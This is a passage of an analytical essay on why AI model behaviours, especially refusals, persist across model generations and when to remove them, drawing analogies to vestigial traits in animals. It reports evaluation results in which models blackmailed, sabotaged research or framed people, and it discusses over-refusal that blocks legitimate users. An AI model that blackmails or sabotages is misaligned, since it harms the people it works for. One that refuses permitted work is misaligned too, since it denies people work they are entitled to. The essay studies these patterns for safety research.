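A developer that builds a new model from scratch, without copying the old one's weights, often still uses the old model to write training data. Training a student model to imitate a teacher model's responses is called distillation. OpenAI's goblins probably spread partly through training data written by older models, and Gemini's doubts about the date can spread the same way.

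Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes fine-tuning the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model. The fine-tuned model learned to doubt that it was really 2026 when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, but not when the responses were the ones Olmo had originally trained on. This qualifies the idea that the habit comes from pretraining on older text, because the same pretrained model mostly lost it when the responses came from a different source.

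The researchers tried to stop this by deleting the 734 prompts for which a response mentioned a date, but that had almost no effect. Keeping the prompts and replacing Gemini's responses with Olmo's removed the habit. Evidently, the remaining Gemini responses were enough to teach the habit after the deletion, while the replacements taught the student a different way to respond to dates.

The researchers found the same pattern with blackmail in an artificial test where the model could blackmail someone. Deleting the 540 role-play prompts hardly helped, but replacing the responses did. By contrast, expressions of distress after repeated criticism depended little on which model wrote the responses. So if one habit persists through a particular route, others won't necessarily persist the same way.

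This kind of inheritance need not be exact. The student doubted the date less often than its teacher but attempted blackmail more often. If each new model showed a habit 60% as often as its teacher, and nothing else reinforced it, a habit that appeared in half of the first model's responses would appear in about 11% after three more generations. The increase in blackmail shows that a developer can't rely on such a decline.

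Traits can pass between models through data that seems unrelated to them. In research for its fellows programme, Anthropic describes a teacher model that preferred owls and wrote sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too, but only if both models started from the same base model. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that such traits can survive even after researchers have scrubbed the data. This effect, called subliminal learning, probably doesn't explain the Gemini result, because the teacher and student there had different starting weights. The risk is mainly for developers who train successive models from the same base.

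### Inertia outside the weights

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes four kinds of inertia that may carry present behaviour into future models. Direct inertia includes the inheritance just described and the influence of what people write online about existing models. A new model could read that Claude refuses some kind of request, learn that it is Claude, and refuse those requests too. Forethought expects developers to overcome direct inertia fairly easily for specific habits they notice, but less easily for broad attitudes. The successful replacement of Gemini's responses supports the expectation about specific habits, though finding the right prompts took some searching.

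Institutional inertia within the company can preserve a behaviour. Its lawyers, engineers and managers may have spent months agreeing on what the model should refuse, and its training systems may depend on that policy. The existing behaviour has been used in billions of conversations, so its faults are mostly known, while a new policy might have undiscovered faults. The people who wrote the old rules may also be proud of them.

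User-and-developer inertia arises because people get used to a model and build software around it. A company might rely on a model to refuse harmful requests and have no filter of its own. If a later model stopped refusing, the company would need to add one. This inertia applies only to existing uses, so developers are freer to decide how models should behave in new ones.

Norm-setting inertia depends on what the public expects. If people know that models don't favour their makers or a political party, a company that changed this behaviour would face complaints and perhaps regulation. Public pressure is probably stronger for behaviour that people think is good, but close scrutiny could make any change difficult. Forethought is unsure how strong this inertia will become, and more competition among developers could weaken it.

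Whether a lasting behaviour is vestigial depends partly on why it has been kept. If a customer's software depends on a refusal, the refusal has a current use and may be a co-opted trait. A refusal that survives only because nobody wants to reopen an old argument gains no use from that reluctance, so it can still be a vestige. A well-tested rule kept because the alternatives are risky falls between these cases, since avoiding unknown faults is a real benefit but may be temporary.

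### Biology's three predictions

In animals, a useless behaviour should last longer if it puts little burden on the animal, is rarely triggered or is tied to a useful behaviour. All three predictions apply to trained models in some form, but they mean something different in the context of training.

Reinforcement learning puts little pressure on a habit that barely lowers the score, even if the habit harms users. The formula doesn't push the model either way when scores are equal, and Composer's broken requests ended when Cursor began to penalise them. But such a habit has little protection from supervised fine-tuning, which favours the responses in the examples whether or not the alternatives do any harm. It is also exposed to interference, as in the model that learned to exploit its opponent.

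Rare triggers help a habit last if they are rare in the later training, whatever happens after release. Suppose that a fraction q of training prompts trigger a refusal. The direct push on it from an average prompt is then

q × p(1 − p)(r_refuse − r_answer)

A refusal could obstruct 10,000 pharmacists a day and still receive no direct push from training, because q is zero if no training prompt resembles their questions. An animal's harmful behaviour can't escape selection this way, because selection acts on it whenever it affects survival or reproduction. The misaligned answers that remained in the coding format fit the prediction, although the harmless conversations seem to have weakened them too, which suggests that interference can affect a behaviour even when its trigger is absent.

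Entanglement with other behaviours can make a habit harder or easier to remove. Gemini still expressed doubts about the date after the most relevant prompts were deleted, apparently because other responses supported those doubts. But training on health advice nearly eliminated misalignment that had come from insecure code, because the bad behaviour in the two areas was connected. In animals, selection for a useful trait usually preserves the traits entangled with it. In a model, later training can preserve or change the behaviour a habit is entangled with, and the habit tends to persist or change with it.

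None of these experiments separately varied the penalty for refusing, the frequency of the request and the refusal's entanglement with useful behaviour, all on the same kind of refusal. A developer could do so by training several copies of one model to refuse a harmless kind of request. Some copies would learn this refusal together with a useful one. Some would be penalised for refusing in later training and others would not, and some would meet the request often and others rarely. After the same number of further training steps, the developer would count refusals of requests in both the original wording and new wording, to avoid mistaking a dormant habit for a lost one.

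## When to remove a behaviour that seems useless

Even a developer who knows how to train a habit away has to decide whether to do it. Suppose that a model refuses a certain kind of request and nobody can say what the refusal achieves. The argument for removing it has three premises:

1. The refusal has no visible use.
2. Whatever has no visible use has no use.
3. Removing something that has no use is safe.

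If all three premises are true, removing the refusal is safe. The first is based on what people have observed, so its strength depends on where they looked. The other two are general claims, so a single counterexample would refute either.

### What tests can miss

In April 2026 Anthropic was preparing its coding tool, Claude Code, for Opus 4.7, a new and rather wordy model. It added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, limiting final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing revealed no harm. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and found that the word limit reduced performance by 3% on one evaluation. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after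 releasing it.

That line was new, not a vestige, but an evaluation that can't detect the harm from adding a line may not detect the harm from deleting one either.

Small effects are easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 80% of coding tasks and would solve 77% after some change. With 100 tasks for each version, chance often produces a gap of six percentage points, so a real loss of three would be hard to tell from chance. A developer would need about 2,900 separate tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting it.

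Rare effects are even harder to detect. If a refusal matters in one conversation in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of including such a case. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 conversations. Testers can write rare cases themselves, but only the ones they think of.

### Uses that nobody had noticed

The pituitary gland looked useless to Wiedersheim because its effects appear elsewhere in the body. Similarly, a refusal can look useless because the harm it prevents, if it works, might have happened weeks later and to someone who never used the model.

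While simplifying a harness (the software that surrounds a model and organises its work), an engineer at Anthropic found that some of its parts had hidden uses. The harness had a planner that turned a short request into a full specification, a generator that built the application one feature at a time, and an evaluator that tested the result and reported faults. The engineer first cut the harness back radically, but performance fell and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered.

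The engineer then removed the parts one by one. Opus 4.6, a newer model, no longer needed to build one feature at a time, but it still needed the planner, without which it built applications with fewer features. The evaluator was an unnecessary expense on work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still caught faults in more difficult work. Someone who had tested only easy tasks would have concluded that the evaluator was useless.

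A model's written reasoning can mislead an observer in the same way. In the loan experiment, the reasoning looked like a leftover, but the model followed the hidden rule much less reliably without it.

Removing one part at a time can also go wrong, because two parts may back each other up. Suppose a filter and a trained refusal each independently stop 90% of dangerous requests. Out of ten dangerous test requests, the two together let through 0.1 on average, and either one alone lets through 1. One team might see no failures with both safeguards and one failure without the refusal, attribute the difference to chance, and remove the refusal. If another team had meanwhile tested the filter the same way and removed it too, all ten requests would get through.

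### Old defences and new enemies

Even a behaviour that is useless today may be needed later. Threespine sticklebacks that colonised freshwater lakes lived for up to 20,000 years without predatory fish, until people stocked some of the lakes with trout and their relatives. *The Effects of Relaxed and Reversed Selection by Predators* (2007) tested how strongly sticklebacks reacted to a model trout, comparing fish from the sea, from a lake without trout, and from a lake that people had stocked for nearly 25 years. Fish from the trout-free lake reacted only slightly less than the sea fish, and fish from the stocked lake reacted much more strongly than either.

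Wund, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of antipredator behaviour following relaxed and reversed selection*, found a similar pattern in three populations of each kind. They compared wild and laboratory-raised fish and concluded that the differences were partly learned and partly genetic. Their results also count against one version of the multipredator hypothesis, in which predatory birds had been enough to preserve the response to fish.

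Rayner and colleagues suggest that the surviving behaviour may have helped the sticklebacks to resist the trout, because selection could build on it. The evidence for this is indirect. The sea fish responded weakly to trout too, so the lake fish had kept only a modest response, and neither study included a lake whose fish had lost the response altogether. The risk of losing a defence is clearer in the case of armour. Many lake populations had lost much of theirs, which contributed to the extinction of at least one population after people introduced pike.

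The village weavers of Hispaniola kept a defence that was harder to recognise. In Africa, these birds throw out the eggs of a cuckoo whose eggs resemble their own. Their descendants on Hispaniola had no such parasite for at least two centuries, until the shiny cowbird arrived in the 1970s. In *The decline of an adaptation*, Cruz and Wiley (1989) put foreign eggs in the island birds' nests. The birds mostly accepted them, and Cruz and Wiley suggested that the defence had declined.

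Lahti (2006), in *Persistence of egg recognition in the absence of cuckoo brood parasitism*, showed that the choice of eggs explained much of this result. When Lahti selected test eggs roughly as Cruz and Wiley had, the birds rejected 15% of those that differed from their own. When Lahti used more varied eggs, following a later study, they rejected 64%. Lahti also swapped eggs in nests in The Gambia, South Africa and Mauritius, and painted some eggs on Hispaniola in colours found only in Africa. After allowing for how different each egg looked from the bird's own, Lahti found no decline in the island birds' ability to reject foreign eggs.

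*Egg rejection behavior in a population exposed to parasitism* (Cruz, Prather and colleagues, 2008) later reported that weavers on Hispaniola rejected 85.3% of cowbird eggs, and more in areas where cowbirds were present. The birds could therefore defend themselves against a parasite their ancestors had never met. Their ancestors' exposure to cuckoos explains less of this defence than it seems to, because cowbird eggs look nothing like the island weavers' eggs and, as Lahti points out, a much cruder ability would be enough to recognise them.

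Something similar could happen to the model in the sealed laboratory, where refusing to write attack code has no use. If the company trains the refusal away and later connects the laboratory to the internet, the refusal would be useful again. Unlike a fish population, a developer can keep a copy of the old weights and restore them. This makes removal much safer if somebody notices the problem in time and the harm is repairable. A saved copy doesn't help with an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall the versions people have already downloaded.

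### What a rarely needed refusal is worth

A refusal may also look idle because the case it guards against is rare and severe. Suppose that a model refuses 2,000 harmless requests a day about growing a dangerous microbe, and that each refusal wastes $5 of somebody's time. The refusals then cost $10,000 a day. About once in 1,000 days, a request comes from someone who would use the answer to cause $1 billion of damage. In nine cases out of ten, that person finds the answer elsewhere or fails anyway, so refusing prevents the damage only 10% of the time. The expected benefit per day is

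(1/1,000) × 0.10 × $1,000,000,000 = $100,000

The refusal does ten times as much good as harm. But someone who watched every request would have a 97% chance of seeing no dangerous ones in a month, and a 69% chance of seeing none in a year.

This result depends on guesses. If the frequency of disasters, the damage they do and the share that refusing prevents are each a third of what the developer assumed, the benefit falls to about $3,700 a day and the refusal is no longer worth keeping. The benefit also falls below the cost if refusing prevents less than 1% of the disasters, which might happen if a free model gives the same help. The developer couldn't learn that from a log of its own conversations.

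Reasoning like this can be used to defend any refusal, since one can always imagine a large enough disaster. A developer should therefore have to describe who would do the damage, what they would need from the model and why they couldn't easily get it elsewhere. A developer can do this for the microbe, but not for a model's refusal to explain how to kill a Python process.

### Removing something and measuring the result

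Anthropic has tested some of its old precautions by removing them. Its engineers had added context resets to the harness for Sonnet 4.5 because summarising the earlier work didn't stop the model from finishing too early. Each reset gave a fresh copy of the model a written account of the work so far, but an engineer reported that this used extra tokens, took time and made the system more complicated. Opus 4.5 didn't need the resets, so the engineer dropped them and let it work in one continuous session. Anthropic now recommends repeatedly asking what a harness can stop doing, because the assumptions built into it about a model's weaknesses go out of date.

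The company applied this advice on a larger scale in July 2026. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that it deleted more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". One of the old rules was to write no comments in code by default. Earlier models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic had accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong. It replaced the rule with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

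The old rules also did some harm. In Anthropic's use of the tool, a single request could include one instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and another not to add comments. The model usually worked out what the user wanted, but resolving the contradiction took effort. For the newer models, the rule about comments meets the four-part test about as clearly as the resets do, if we again substitute an engineer's intention for training.

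The deleted lines may not all have been useless. Anthropic says it introduced strong rules partly to prevent disasters such as deleted files, and a coding evaluation may contain few situations in which a model is likely to delete the wrong file. Anthropic's tests had also missed a harmful line three months earlier. After that mistake, the company promised to test every change to the prompt on a broad set of evaluations for each model, and to introduce risky changes gradually. Testing each model separately makes sense because a rule that is vestigial for one model can still be necessary for another.

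In both cases, the leftover was in the instructions or software around the model, where an engineer can delete a line and restore it later. Removing a trained refusal takes more training, which can alter other behaviour too. To separate the effects of removing the refusal from those of extra training, a developer could train one copy of the model to drop the refusal and give another copy the same amount of unrelated training. The developer should then test both copies on ordinary requests, requests that the refusal wrongly blocks, and written examples of the severe cases it might be preventing. A trial with a small share of users would help find common problems, but waiting for a rare disaster to occur among them would be reckless.

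### Teaching the reason with the rule

If a model learned why it should refuse, it might recognise when the reason no longer applies. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. In it, Anthropic generally favours good judgement over strict rules and tries to explain the rules it does include. It gives reasons even for the few things it never wants Claude to do. Anthropic hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out the rules itself and to act well in cases they don't cover.

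There is some evidence that teaching models the reasons for good behaviour helps them behave well in new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started with a model that behaved badly in 22% of tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The examples with this discussion came from a model with extra instructions, so they may have differed in other ways too.

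The researchers then trained on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These were much less like the tests, but they produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text. This is an encouraging sign that training can carry over to settings it didn't cover.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a policy with the same five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the reasons for them, and the third was as long as the second but gave more detailed rules instead of reasons. Both longer versions led to better behaviour than the bare rules. Reasons had the clearest advantage in reducing how often a model reinterpreted its safety policy to justify doing harm. In one Qwen model, the rate of this was 20% with bare rules, 12% with extra rules and 2% with reasons.

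In one experiment, researchers gave two copies of a model identical training on which cheeses to prefer. Before that training, one copy had read documents that explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other had read documents that explained them by a liking for American things. After the training, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The reason a model learns for a habit can therefore determine how it extends that habit to other subjects.

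None of these experiments tested whether a model drops a rule once the reason for it is gone. The cheese experiment suggests a way to test this. One copy of a model could learn that it should refuse questions about lethal doses because an anonymous user may be suicidal, and another that it should refuse because models get doses wrong. Pharmacists in the locked hospital pharmacy would then ask both copies about lethal doses. If the reasons matter, the first copy should begin to help and the second should still refuse, because a wrong figure can mislead a pharmacist too.

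A model that responds to reasons is also easier to deceive, because a false claim about the setting can make it drop a refusal that is still needed. Explaining the rule tells the model which facts matter, but somebody still has to give it reliable information about those facts.

### Replacing flat refusals

According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues consider this appropriate for early models, such as GPT-4 at its launch in 2023, but too crude for newer ones that can reason about what is safe to say. If they are right, the flat refusal had outlived its purpose because the models had improved.

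The new method, safe completion, judges the answer instead of the request. One score, s, measures how well the answer follows the safety policy, and another, h, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

Suppose someone asks a question that could serve a good or a bad purpose. A dangerous, fully detailed answer has a safety score s of 0 and earns nothing. A bare refusal is perfectly safe, but with a helpfulness score h of 0.1 it earns only 0.1. General guidance with an s of 1 and an h of 0.6 earns 0.6. Selection that once favoured the bare refusal now works against it whenever the model can find something safe and useful to say. A weakness of the formula is that helpfulness can make up for a mild violation. An answer with an h of 0.9 and an s of 0.8 would earn 0.72, more than the entirely safe guidance.

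Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of the method by training two otherwise matched models, one with each approach, and giving human reviewers 2,000 real prompts related to illegal behaviour. The reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse, and found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. In a separate automated test, the new model's helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. The human comparisons are better evidence, because part of that rise comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal gets the lowest mark and safety advice gets a point more.

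Training a model with safe completions doesn't always give legitimate users more help. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone asks for the electrical details of a circuit for igniting fireworks from a distance. An older model, o3, gave full figures when the question sounded technical and refused when it sounded more suspicious. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, withheld the figures even when the question sounded technical, and instead suggested consulting the manufacturer's data and offered a circuit template without numbers. That is more consistent, but a licensed firework operator would have got more help from o3.

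*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method adds these without changing which requests the model refuses. This could make a justified refusal more useful, but if the refusal has lost its purpose, the user is still refused and gets an explanation of a rule that should no longer apply.

### Checking users and planning for change

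Verified access, such as Anthropic's scheme for security professionals, directly addresses the problem that a model can't confirm who is asking. The case for the scheme is mostly this reasoning, because Anthropic hasn't published how often verified customers are still refused or how often attackers pass the checks.

The microbe example shows how good the checks would have to be. Suppose they approve 90% of the harmless users, which reduces the daily cost of refusing from $10,000 to $1,000. If they also wrongly approve 5% of the dangerous people, the expected benefit falls from $100,000 to $95,000, and the checks are worth $4,000 a day more than refusing everybody. If they approve more than 9% of the dangerous people, they are worse than refusing everybody. This limit would be higher for requests that could do less damage.

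Forethought recommends preparing to change a behaviour before the change becomes urgent. A developer could write an alternative policy, consult the people affected, and build the training data and tests for the new behaviour. It could also train a small internal model on the alternative policy to find the policy's faults. Forethought is mainly concerned with large questions, such as how far future models should trust their own moral reasoning, and it worries that developers under pressure would copy the old policy into each new model. It argues for this preparation but reports no trial of it.

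The same preparation would suit ordinary refusals and would take less work. When a developer introduces a refusal, it could record the harm it expects to prevent, the kind of user it has in mind and the change that should prompt a review, such as a new identity check or a free model with the same abilities. It could also save the test cases that led to the rule. A later team could then test whether the refusal still serves its original purpose. To do the same for the pituitary or the rattlesnake's tail, biologists would have to reconstruct millions of years of history.
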